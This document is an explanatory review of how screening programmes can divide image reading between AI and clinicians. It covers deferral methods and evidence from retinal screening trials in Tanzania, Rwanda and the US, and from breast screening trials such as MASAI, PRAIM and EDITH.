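In a US collection of mammograms, CoDoC helped even though the AI was much worse than the radiologists. It reduced recalls for further tests from 159 to 88 per 1,000 exams and halved the number of readings, with no loss of sensitivity. That test included only about 30 cancers, so it provides little evidence about missed disease.

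CoDoC did not always help. In Bangladesh, Dvijotham and colleagues used it with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays to decide who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three systems but did not help the two most accurate. Even when the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by letting it learn from the test cases, it barely improved results for those two systems, so no rule based on their scores alone could have helped much.

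Deferral therefore works only if clinicians are right where the AI is wrong and the programme can identify those cases in advance. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that, on liver scans, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI was better at diagnosing early scarring. Combining them reduced the need for radiologists' readings by 74% to 92%. A retinal programme could check its own stored images for similar differences before it buys a deferral system.

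Google funded the CoDoC study and employed most of its authors. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical, because CoDoC had made no decisions about real patients.

### Training the routing rule directly

Learning to defer trains a model, often called a router, to decide whether the AI or the clinician should read each case. Unlike CoDoC, the router can use the image as well as the AI's score. Some versions train the router and the diagnostic AI together, while others leave the diagnostic AI unchanged.

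Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, give the basic loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. With a cost added for the clinician's time, the loss for each case is:

g × AI's error + (1 − g) × (clinician's error + cost of the reading)

Here g is the probability that the router leaves the case to the AI, and each error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the opening example, the average loss is 0.06 if the AI decides and 0.04 plus the reading cost if the clinician does. The AI therefore has the lower average loss when the reading cost is above 0.02 of an error, or 2 units if an error counts as 100 units.

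Training works by small adjustments, but an error jumps straight from 0 to 1, so researchers substitute a smoother loss. One version gives a model three possible outputs, "disease", "no disease" and "defer", with probabilities that add up to 1. Its loss is:

−log P(correct diagnosis) − β × log P(defer)

With perfect training, the model defers whenever the probability that its best diagnosis is right is below β. For example, it defers a case on which it would be right 94% of the time if β is 0.96, but decides that case itself if β is 0.93. When clinician readings are available, researchers can replace β with 1 for each case the clinician got right and 0 for each case they got wrong. The model then learns to defer when the clinician is more likely to be right than it is.

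### Deferral with or without AI advice

In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used a router that could leave a case to the AI or send it to a clinician, with or without the AI's answer. The extra choice of whether to show the answer is useful because AI advice helps clinicians on some cases and not on others.

They used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI advice, looking for 14 findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with advice 92.3%. The router reached 97.5% while deferring 38.2% of cases. Ordinary learning to defer, without the advice option, reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone.

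The best routers did not use the X-ray images, and one of them used only the name of the finding. Such a router sends a given finding to the same place for every patient, for example one finding always to the AI and another always to a radiologist. Deferring 38% of cases to radiologists would correspond to deferring roughly five of the 14 findings.

A programme that screens for one disease would gain little from that kind of rule, because it checks every patient for the same condition. The rule may be more useful for software that checks for several eye diseases or assesses retinopathy and maculopathy separately.

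The results also come from pooled readings, because different radiologists read different images. In practice, a deferred case would go to one person, who might be less accurate than the pool. Accuracy also weights misses and false positives equally, so the study does not show which the router prevented. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on two larger collections and again found a gain, but they had to simulate the readings with AI advice.

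They describe their study as the first to evaluate learning to defer on real medical images with human readings. That may be true of this training method, but CoDoC had already learned from real clinicians' decisions. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) had also studied how to divide retinal photographs between an algorithm and human experts.

### Uncertainty measures against learned deferral

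In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared two learned methods for deferring cases with five measures of uncertainty. They used 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, and checked whether accuracy improved on the images that each method did not defer to a clinician.

With three of the uncertainty measures, deferring more images to clinicians made the AI more accurate on the rest, as intended. The best, SWAG, estimates uncertainty by comparing the answers of slightly different versions of the same model. With Monte Carlo dropout, another popular measure, deferring more images made the AI less accurate on the rest.

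The learned methods helped at first, but their performance began to fall once they deferred about 15% of images in one case and 40% in the other. Small changes in the penalty for deferring an image also caused large changes in the number deferred. A programme would find this hard to manage, because a slight adjustment could double its graders' workload.

One method that learned which images to defer to clinicians mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not the AI would have classified them correctly. Wundram and Baumgartner consider this an unwanted shortcut. In screening, it would send many glaucoma images to clinicians, but a programme could not rely on this because the method was not designed to do it.

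The same method had done well in its developers' own tests. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) tested it on detecting fluid around the lungs and found that adding uncertainty to learned deferral cut the share of deferred patients from 69% to 36% with no loss of performance.

Wundram and Baumgartner had no clinician readings, so their study shows how well each method finds the AI's errors but not whether a clinician would have corrected them. Sending clinicians the errors they can correct is the main reason for using learned deferral. The diagnostic models were also weak, detecting between 39% and 71% of glaucoma cases. The results favour simple uncertainty measures for a programme that has no record of its clinicians' errors, but they do not show which approach is better when such a record exists.

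### Whether past readings predict future ones

Training a routing rule requires a true outcome that does not depend on the clinician's reading. The breast studies used biopsies and follow-up, and the tuberculosis study used a laboratory test. In English retinal screening, the final grade for most normal images is the first grader's answer. A rule trained on those records would treat the grader as correct every time and send too many cases to clinicians. A retinal programme would first need a panel of experts to re-grade a sample, including images that both the AI and the grader had called normal.

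Clinicians may also use different definitions of referable disease. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), some retinal specialists counted a wider area of exudates as referable macular oedema than others did, and the researchers had to exclude all the specialists' independent oedema grades from later analyses. A routing rule trained on such readings could treat a difference in definitions as a difference in skill, and its predictions would fail once everyone used the same definition.

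The method can still work when clinicians differ from one another. In the English breast data, CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose past decisions it had not learned from. On average, sensitivity rose by 5.4 percentage points and specificity by 0.9. However, those radiologists all worked in the same national programme and had read the usual mix of easy and hard exams. A grader who receives only deferred cases may perform differently.

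### New cameras and populations

A change of camera or population can make an AI's confidence misleading. In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound*, a model trained on one public collection did poorly on another, and its uncertainty did not reliably identify the cases it missed. Wundram and Baumgartner tried their models on photographs from a camera that was not used for the original collection, but none classified the images well enough to make a test of deferral worthwhile.

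Some systems can recognise poor photographs and defer them to a clinician. *MultiRetNet* (She and Spivakovsky, 2025) describes one for diabetic retinopathy, trained with 100 photographs that had been artificially blurred, rotated or recoloured. The best version separated these perfectly from ordinary photographs, but two similar versions were only 57% and 60% accurate. Real photographs may be poor in other ways, and the AI can still misread a sharp photograph from an unfamiliar camera.

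When an AI is less accurate on a new population, training a new deferral rule on local cases can help. Dvijotham and colleagues did this with their breast AI, which they had trained on UK and US mammograms and which lost accuracy on a new US population. They left the AI itself unchanged. Together, the AI and the new rule cut readings by 55% and reduced recalls from 127 to 96 per 1,000, while finding about as many cancers as the local radiologists. A retinal programme should therefore expect to retrain its deferral rule whenever it changes cameras, software or the population it screens.

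### Queues and tired readers

In the opening example, the clinician's advantage was only 2 percentage points. If tiredness raised the clinician's error rate from 4% to 6%, deferring cases would have no benefit, even if the reading were free. Most methods assume that clinicians perform equally well all day.

Zhang and colleagues' router also takes into account how many cases the clinician has already read. In one of their simulated sessions, the reader's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% during a warm-up and then falls towards 50%. The router leaves more cases to the AI as the reader tires, and it outperformed methods that did not account for fatigue. The readers' errors were simulated and the images were not retinal, so a screening programme would need to measure how its own graders' accuracy changes during a session before using such a router.

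Waiting is another drawback of a clinician's reading, especially for someone who may have urgent disease. Zhan's system sends cases only to available readers and limits the average share of cases it defers. It lowered the penalty assigned to errors on 899 glaucoma test images, but one of the three image collections had no expert readings, so Zhan generated substitutes. When grader time is fixed, a programme should first defer the cases where a clinician's reading is expected to help most. The AI would then decide the remaining cases, including some on which a clinician would have done better.

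None of these studies tested deferral prospectively in a retinal screening programme. In a safe first trial, graders would read every image as usual while the software recorded which cases it would have deferred. An expert panel could then re-grade a random sample of the cases the AI would have kept, both flagged and cleared, to count the false referrals and missed disease that would otherwise go unnoticed.

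## Weighing human review against a same-day result

The calculations so far count only the time graders spend reading images, but waiting for a grader can also cause patients to drop out of the programme. If a grader reads the images days after the visit, someone has to contact the patient, who has gone home, and persuade them to travel to a specialist. AI can give a result while the patient is still in the clinic, but if nobody checks that result, more people will travel unnecessarily.

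Accuracy figures show neither effect. Suppose one pathway detects 95% of referable disease and 40% of the patients it detects see a specialist, while another detects 76% and 50% of its detected patients see one. Both pathways get 38% of people with referable disease to a specialist.

### The Tanzanian trial

From 2010 to 2020, a mobile team photographed patients at diabetes clinics across the Kilimanjaro region of Tanzania. Trainee ophthalmologists at the referral hospital graded the images, usually a few weeks later, and the service sent the results by text or phone. Tanzania has no widely available postal service, and some patients, particularly older and poorer ones, have little or no access to a phone. Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues (2024) report in *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* that only 42% of the patients referred with potentially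 sight-threatening retinopathy went to the hospital.

The team then ran a randomised trial with 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, published in The Lancet Global Health in October 2026. In the AI group, SELENA+, the software Singapore uses, determined who was referred, and a member of the screening team gave patients the result and counselling during the visit. In the standard group, a trainee graded the images at the hospital, and patients who needed referral were told by phone or text, typically two to four weeks later. The counselling followed the same script in both groups.

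Under the trial's protocol, nobody checked the AI's referrals before patients heard about them. Trainees graded the AI group's images later. If they saw referable disease that the AI had missed, a senior grader looked at the images, and the team contacted the patient if that grader agreed. This allowed the team to catch missed disease, though with a delay, but the pathway had no equivalent check for false referrals.

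The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that 35.9% of people with referable disease in the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% in the standard group. Among those who attended, the average wait was 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group.

The trial compared whole pathways, so a faster result may explain only part of the difference. Patients in the AI group also spoke to someone face to face. The researchers planned to count everyone whom UK-certified graders judged to have referable disease, including people whose disease the AI or the trainee had missed. If the AI detected 92% of the disease and the trainees 70%, for example, attendance among people told to go would have been about 39% in the AI group and 26% in the trainee group, which is less than double.

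The eight-week limit also favoured the AI group, because it ran from the day of screening. A patient who received their result after four weeks had only four weeks left to attend. Cleland and colleagues chose eight weeks because a shorter limit would have been even less fair to the standard group. Most of the 26-day difference in time to attendance is probably due to the wait for the result.

The researchers also planned to count people without referable disease who travelled to the hospital, but the centre's summary of the results does not give that number. Their protocol allows a rough estimate. They expected 22.5% of participants to have referable disease, and they cited a Zambian study in which SELENA+ had a sensitivity of 92.25% and a specificity of 89.04%. At those rates, the AI would have referred about 250 people with referable disease and 100 without it. That many unnecessary referrals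 seems acceptable given the higher attendance, but this depends on referable disease being so common.

Nearly two-thirds of the people with referable disease in the AI group still did not attend in time. The Tanzanian health ministry, which collaborated on the trial, has committed to using AI in diabetic eye screening in several regions. Those programmes will need to find out why so many people do not attend in time.

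### How much a few days matter

A trial in Rwanda came closer to measuring the effect of delay alone. Researchers screened 827 people with AI and randomised the 275 it flagged, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*. One group received the AI's result immediately in a colour-coded report. The other heard by text and phone three to five days later, after human grading. Attendance was 51.5% in the first group and 39.6% in the second.

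A delay of less than a week therefore seems to have reduced attendance by nearly a quarter. The estimate is imprecise because the gap is only about 15 people, and the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 24 percentage points. A printed report may also persuade people better than a text message, regardless of when it arrives.

*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined this trial with five other studies published before the Tanzanian results.

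| Study | Comparison group | Attended, AI group | Attended, comparison group | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, young people (randomised) | Told to have an eye examination, without screening | 64% | 22% | Low |
| Rwanda (randomised) | AI flag, but result only after human grading | 51.5% | 39.6% | Low |
| China | Human grading | 77.8% | 58.4% | Low to moderate |
| US, primary care | Earlier patients told to have an eye examination, without screening | 55.4% | 18.7% | Serious |
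| San Francisco Bay Area | Human grading | 35.5% | 12.0% | Serious |
| Thailand | Human grading | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% | Serious |

On average, patients in the AI pathways were 1.89 times as likely to attend (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). Attendance rose by about 24 percentage points, or about one more completed referral for every four people referred. Results varied so much between studies that this average is a poor forecast for any one programme. The I² statistic, which estimates the share of this variation not explained by chance, was 91.9%.

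The two largest gains came from studies that compared AI screening with no screening. The unscreened patients had no particular reason to think their eyes were damaged, whereas patients in the AI groups had just received an abnormal result. An abnormal result from a human grader might have persuaded many of them too. The four comparisons with human grading are more relevant to the decision about review, and their gains ranged from about 12 to 24 points.

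Some of those gains came from other changes. The Chinese patients received an AI-written report with treatment advice, and the Thai patients received text reminders. The manuscript also gives two different figures for the Thai comparison group. It reports no statistically significant difference between the Thai groups, but with the sample sizes it lists, the difference would be significant by a standard test using either figure. The Rwandan result remains the best guide to the effect of a short delay.

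### The Bay Area comparison

Of the six studies, only the Bay Area study also tested a hybrid, in which specialists checked the AI's flags before patients got a result. Dow and colleagues' accuracy study, discussed earlier, found that this check removed nearly all the false alerts. A possible drawback is slower results. In their attendance study, *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (2023), the AI pathway returned results within 48 hours, while the human and hybrid pathways took up to seven days.

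| Pathway | People with a positive result | Attended the university eye institute |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 279 | 99 (35.5%) |
| Human only | 117 | 14 (12.0%) |
| AI, then human check | 103 | 12 (11.7%) |

The threefold difference probably overstates the effect of delay. It counts only visits to one institute, and 69.2% of the AI patients saw an ophthalmologist somewhere within 90 days, so many patients in the other two groups may also have gone elsewhere. The human pathway also ran first, for 18 months from September 2019, so it covered the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people put off appointments.

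More of the AI patients' visits were probably unnecessary, too. In the accuracy study, only about half of the AI's flags were correct. If the same was true here, about 50 of the 99 visits were needed, compared with nearly all of the 12 in the hybrid pathway.

### Rejected images and slow connections

A same-day result depends on a usable image and, for some systems, an internet connection. The Thai clinics mentioned earlier had trouble with both. Accuracy was less of a problem in a later Thai study of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for vision-threatening retinopathy, comparable to those of retina specialists who read the images as a check.

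Poor images remained a problem. Leigh and colleagues list 58.3% of images as ungradable in the Thai attendance study, where staff did not use drops for the first few months.

Human review of an image that the AI has rejected does little to reduce attendance, because there is no same-day result to delay. Without a review, the clinic has to send the patient to a specialist or ask them to come back. In the Bay Area accuracy study, specialists could read roughly nine in ten of the image sets that the AI had rejected. A clinic can also give the patient drops and retake the photographs before they leave. The Tanzanian team gave everyone drops and waited 30 minutes before taking photographs, which lengthens the visit but may save a journey.

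Internet access also affects human review. Cleland and colleagues chose SELENA+ partly because it works offline. A clinic that needs offline software cannot rely on a distant specialist to check its results the same day.

### Four ways to time the review

The earlier example of 10,000 people, with 950 correct flags and 1,800 false alerts, illustrates the trade-off between human review and a same-day result. The comparison assumes that the grader judges 95% of each group correctly and that people with false alerts attend as often as people with disease. It also assumes that attendance is 51.5% after a same-day result and 39.6% after a delayed one, as in the Rwandan trial.

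| Arrangement | People with disease who reach a specialist | Needless journeys |
|---|---|---|
| Grader checks flags first, result days later | 357 | 36 |
| Same-day result, no check | 489 | 927 |
| Grader checks flags while the patient waits | 465 | 46 |
| Provisional same-day result, grader checks later | 470 | 222 |

The last row assumes that when the grader overturns a flag, the programme can reach 80% of those patients before they travel. That is plausible if the grader reads the images within a few days, since the Tanzanian patients took an average of 10.9 days to attend. The drawback is that about 1,700 people first hear that they may have eye disease and then, if the programme can reach them, that they do not.

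A provisional result is also safer than a delayed one if the programme loses touch with a patient. Someone still waiting for a result may never learn they have the disease, while for someone with a provisional referral the worst outcome is usually a needless journey. Staff need to tell patients that the result may change, but no study described here measured whether that warning makes people less likely to attend.

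Checking flagged photographs while the patient waits gives the best balance, provided that a grader is available throughout the clinic. A clinic that screens 40 people a day would have about 11 flagged sets of photographs. Graders in the Lingtou study took about 22 seconds per photograph, and at that speed the 11 sets would take around 15 minutes to read. One remote grader could therefore cover several clinics, but would have to answer within minutes instead of reading a batch at the end of the week.

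If a same-day grader can read only a few sets of images, the programme could reserve that time for cases the AI marks as severe and give patients with milder flags a provisional result. If nobody can read images the same day, the programme should refer patients with severe flags immediately, because delay is most dangerous for them. At the accuracy reported from Thailand, about half of these flags would be correct if 5% of patients had vision-threatening disease. The programme must first check how often the software grades severe disease as mild, since one product in the London comparison cleared a third of proliferative cases at its stricter threshold.

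### Travel, attendance and specialist capacity

In the example, an unchecked same-day result brings 132 more people with disease to a specialist than a delayed check does, but it also causes 891 more needless journeys, or about seven for each additional person with disease seen. This ratio changes sharply with the setting.

| Setting | Needless journeys per extra person with disease who reaches a specialist |
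|---|---|
| Disease prevalence and AI accuracy expected in Tanzania | 1.5 |
| Original example (10% prevalence) | 7 |
| Original example at 2% prevalence | 37 |
| Original example, if delay has no effect on attendance | 36 |

An unchecked result is therefore easiest to justify where referable disease is common, the software raises few false alerts and patients are hard to reach later. It is hardest to justify in a programme like England's, which has graders and can send letters, unless delaying results turns out to lose many patients. If travelling to an appointment costs a day's wages, a false referral does real harm, which favours human review. But the patient may also need a stronger reason to go, which favours a same-day result because staff can discuss it with them in the clinic.

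Limited specialist capacity can reverse the ranking. Suppose the hospital can see only 500 of these patients and takes them as they arrive. With unchecked results, about 173 of the 500 would have referable disease. With a delayed check, only 393 people would come, but 357 of them would have the disease. The check would more than double the number of people with disease who were seen, even though some patients would not come because of the delay.

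Where a specialist works in the same building, patients can have the same-day result and the check together. *From Algorithm to Care* describes a glaucoma programme in Odisha, India, that did not use AI. In that programme, 96.0% of people referred within the base hospital attended their further examination, compared with 58.2% of those referred from community settings. People already at a hospital may be more willing to attend, so distance may not explain the whole gap.

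A programme that keeps its delayed check can also pay for help with attendance. In a randomised glaucoma trial in New York, described in the same review, 51.8% of people who had a navigator to help them through the process attended their first office examination, compared with 38.1% of those who had usual care. That gain is about as large as the gain from immediate results in Rwanda. The patients and diseases differed, but where specialist appointments are scarce, a few phone calls may be a better use of money than referring everyone the AI flags.

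## What breast screening trials show about dividing the reading

The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers found no randomised trial of AI as a reader in England's retinal pathway. In breast screening, a Swedish randomised trial of AI as a reader includes more than 100,000 women, and a much larger British trial began inviting women in November 2026.

Breast screening suits these trials because most organised European programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, a consensus or arbitration process usually decides the result if the two radiologists disagree or both suspect cancer. Researchers can therefore remove one reading, or give it to AI, while a radiologist still looks at every woman's images. They can then count the women recalled for more tests, the cancers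 confirmed by biopsy, and the false positives, meaning recalled women who don't have cancer.

Breast screening trials can also count much of the disease that screening missed by tracking interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screen is due, often because the woman has noticed a symptom. Retinal screening has no ready equivalent, because someone with missed retinopathy may notice nothing until the next photographs or long after.

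### MASAI: one reader or two, depending on the score

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to the usual two readings or to AI-supported reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that software called Transpara gave each examination in the AI-supported group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 and the few that the software could not score.

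The radiologists could see the score while they read. For scores of 8 or more, the software could also mark suspicious areas on the images, but the radiologists were supposed to turn the marks on only at the end of the reading. About the top 1% of examinations had an "extra-high risk" label, and radiologists were supposed to recall the women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They could send any difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

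The table combines these results with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Result | Two readers | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Recalls | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| False positives | 765 | 772 |
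| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading cut the number of readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers. It led to 83 more recalls but only seven more false positives. However, women aged 60 and over in the AI-supported group had a higher false positive rate than those in the other group.

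False positives stayed level overall because the radiologists rejected most of the AI's flags. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women with an extra-high-risk label, even though their instructions favoured recall. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls, an increase of more than a third.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. It passed, with a rate 12% lower (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). This does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", and the count was lower (about 82 against 93), but chance could easily explain a difference of 11.

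The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so might otherwise have been found at the next screen, and some might never have caused harm, but both kinds raise sensitivity. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, meaning they had grown into surrounding tissue, and the group had no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers. If AI is finding harmful cancers sooner, the next screening round should find fewer advanced ones.

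MASAI changed both how many people read each examination and what they knew when they read it. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, hoping they would recall fewer healthy women when the score was low and miss fewer cancers when it was high. The trial therefore cannot show how well a single radiologist would have done without the scores and marks. The next section covers the risk that scores and marks mislead readers.

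### PRAIM: an alert after the reader's own decision

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites in which AI could assist radiologists but did not replace either reader. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose whether to use viewing software with AI from the company Vara for that examination. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used the software.

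The software labelled the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as normal. It also identified the most suspicious 1.5%, but the radiologist did not see this label at first. If the radiologist judged one of these examinations unsuspicious, an alert showed the area of concern and prompted a second look.

Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations, fewer than 1% of the AI-supported group. They changed their answer in 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of the recalls that followed an accepted alert found cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalls in the group. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had cancer.

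After statistical adjustment, AI-supported reading found 17.6% more cancers with about the same recall rate. The adjustment matters a great deal because of how the radiologists used their freedom to choose.

Radiologists could see the "normal" labels in the list of examinations waiting to be read. Some read the examinations labelled normal with the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first lacked a useful zoom function. This moved women with suspicious images, and therefore more of the cancers, into the comparison group.

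An invented example shows how badly this could distort the result. Suppose the AI has no effect on reading, and 60 of 10,000 women have detectable cancer. The AI labels 6,000 examinations normal, including those of two women with cancer, and the other 4,000 include 58 cancers. If radiologists use the AI software for all the examinations labelled normal and half of the others, the AI group has 31 cancers among 8,000 women, or 3.9 per 1,000. The comparison group has 29 among 2,000, or 14.5 per 1,000, so the AI would appear to have cut detection by almost three-quarters.

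The real imbalance was much smaller. The AI had labelled 59.4% of examinations normal in the AI group and 53.3% in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the data so that the groups matched on which radiologists had read the examinations and whether the AI had labelled them normal.

| Result | AI group, unadjusted | Comparison group, unadjusted | AI group, adjusted | Comparison group, adjusted |
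|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalls that found cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The AI group had 16% more recalls than the comparison group before adjustment and 2.5% fewer after it. The most likely reason is that the radiologists who used the AI software most also tended to recall more women.

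Eisemann and colleagues tested their method with a placebo analysis, which should show no effect if the adjustment is sound, and found almost none. But the weighting could balance only what they had measured. It accounted for whether the AI had labelled an examination normal, but not for how suspicious the remaining examinations looked. A radiologist who opened a worrying examination and then switched software would still have moved a probable cancer into the comparison group.

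PRAIM's finding on cancer detection is easier to trust than its finding on recalls, because MASAI also found an increase in detection and its radiologists could not choose which women had AI. But about 0.6 of the extra 1.0 cancers per 1,000 in PRAIM were early, non-invasive cancers, so overdiagnosis is a bigger concern than in MASAI. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, and its research team included Vara staff.

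### What happens if nobody reads the "normal" examinations

PRAIM also provides a rough test of an AI filter. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the AI had labelled normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations the AI labelled normal, the recall rate would have been 15% lower than in the comparison group and detection would still have been 16.7% higher.

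The filter would have removed 57% of the readings but saved about 43% of the reading time, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others.

The comparison group's figures help show how often the AI and the reader make the same mistakes, a question raised by the earlier retinal example. The AI labelled 53% of that group's examinations normal. If its errors had been unrelated to the radiologists', about 53% of their false positives would have been among those examinations, but only 17% were. A filter would therefore have prevented about one in six of the radiologists' false positives, compared with one in five in the pessimistic version of the retinal example. A programme without its own data should probably plan with the pessimistic figure.

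A newer trial tested this kind of filter prospectively. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening* reports that, among 31,301 women, having AI exclude low-risk examinations from human reading reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. This design is closer to a retinal AI filter than that of MASAI, in which a radiologist read every examination.

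### EDITH: two uses of AI against the usual two readers

The British trial EDITH will compare two ways of using AI in the same programme. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced in November 2026 that recruitment had started in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites, and that nearly 700,000 women would take part over three years. ISRCTN's registration, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 and describes the trial's three arrangements.

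| Arrangement | Who reads | What goes to arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screening | Two readers | Disagreements |
| AI in place of the second reader | One reader, then the AI | Disagreements |
| AI first | One reader if the AI gives a low likelihood of cancer, two if it gives a high one | Disagreements, and every case with a very high AI score |

When AI reads the mammograms first, the human readers know its result. When AI replaces the second reader, it checks for cancers that the first reader may have missed.

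The researchers will randomise whole clinic days, so every woman screened at a centre on a given day has the same reading arrangement unless she opts out. Readers therefore cannot move difficult cases from one group to another, as some did in PRAIM. If the AI cannot read a woman's mammogram, two people will read it, but the researchers will still count her in her assigned group so that the results include the effects of AI failures.

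The two main outcomes are cancers found and women recalled. The researchers are looking for at least one more cancer per 1,000 women and will accept up to two more recalls per 1,000. Each extra cancer requires a recall, so this allows roughly one extra false positive for each extra cancer. The NHS carries out about 2.1 million breast screens a year, so two more recalls per 1,000 would mean recalling about 4,200 more women a year.

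The trial will also measure arbitration, workload, costs, AI failures and differences between groups of women. It will record reader behaviour, including how long people have been reading and how large their batches are. The tiredness model described earlier had to simulate this kind of data.

The researchers will do the main analysis before they have counted interval cancers, which they will track for three years after screening. If recruitment runs until November 2028 as planned, the interval cancer results cannot be complete before late 2031. Health services may therefore have only detection and recall results when they decide whether to adopt AI.

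Many radiologists would welcome the help. The president of the Royal College of Radiologists told LBC (*NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI in world's largest trial*) that more than one in five breast radiologists are expected to retire by 2030, but that the trial would not be a quick fix. The Department of Health and Social Care had already claimed in *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) that the technology lets one specialist safely do the job of two, but the trial has yet to establish whether this is true.

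*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an earlier study of Google's software, used stored NHS mammograms to simulate replacing the second reader with the software. The simulation suggested that this would cut reading time by 32%. When the researchers then ran the software live at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care, they found they needed to recalibrate its threshold.

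### What carries over to retinal screening

The first difference is how common the disease is. MASAI found cancer in five or six of every 1,000 women, whereas about 130 of every 1,000 retinal screening visits in London involved referable disease. At the same sensitivity, a filter will wrongly clear a larger share of people when the disease is more common. In PRAIM, 1.6% of all the cancers found were in examinations that the AI had labelled normal, or about two for every 10,000 such examinations. EyeArt missed a similar share of referable disease in London, 1.8%, but that was about 45 people for every 10,000 it cleared. Most of those people had mild maculopathy, which is far less dangerous than a missed cancer, but a retinal programme should not assume that its all-clear letters would be as reliable as those in breast screening.

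The potential saving in readings also differs. MASAI cut readings by 44% because every woman in the comparison group had at least two. In the invented retinal round of 1,000 people, graders made 1,370 readings, and 630 people had only one. If that programme copied MASAI, with one grader for everyone and a second only for the 100 people with the highest AI scores, graders would make 1,100 readings, a saving of 20%. The AI filter in the same example saved 47%, but only by leaving more than half of the image sets unread.

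MASAI is therefore good evidence for going from two readers to one when the AI score is low, but not for going from one reader to none, which is what a filter does in retinal screening. PRAIM kept both readers, and in EDITH at least one person will look at every mammogram. In both MASAI and EDITH, a radiologist still has a chance to find a cancer that the AI scored low.

Being recalled is also a greater burden in breast screening than in retinal screening. About a quarter of the women recalled in PRAIM had a biopsy. The University of Warwick's *Information for the public*, written for women invited to EDITH, warns that AI may lead to more recalls, and that further tests can cause anxiety and involve a very small extra radiation risk. Someone wrongly referred after retinal screening usually has an eye examination or more photographs. A retinal programme can therefore reasonably accept more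 false positives for each extra case it finds, provided its clinics have room for the extra patients.

The alert used in PRAIM may be the most useful idea to borrow. An English retinal programme could run AI on the images that a primary grader has called normal, and request a second look only when the score is very high. This would add work, but the AI would check the 90% of those images that no second person now sees. A UK breast study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, used a similar arrangement. When the human readers had decided against recall but the AI had flagged the case, two or three senior readers reviewed the areas it had marked.

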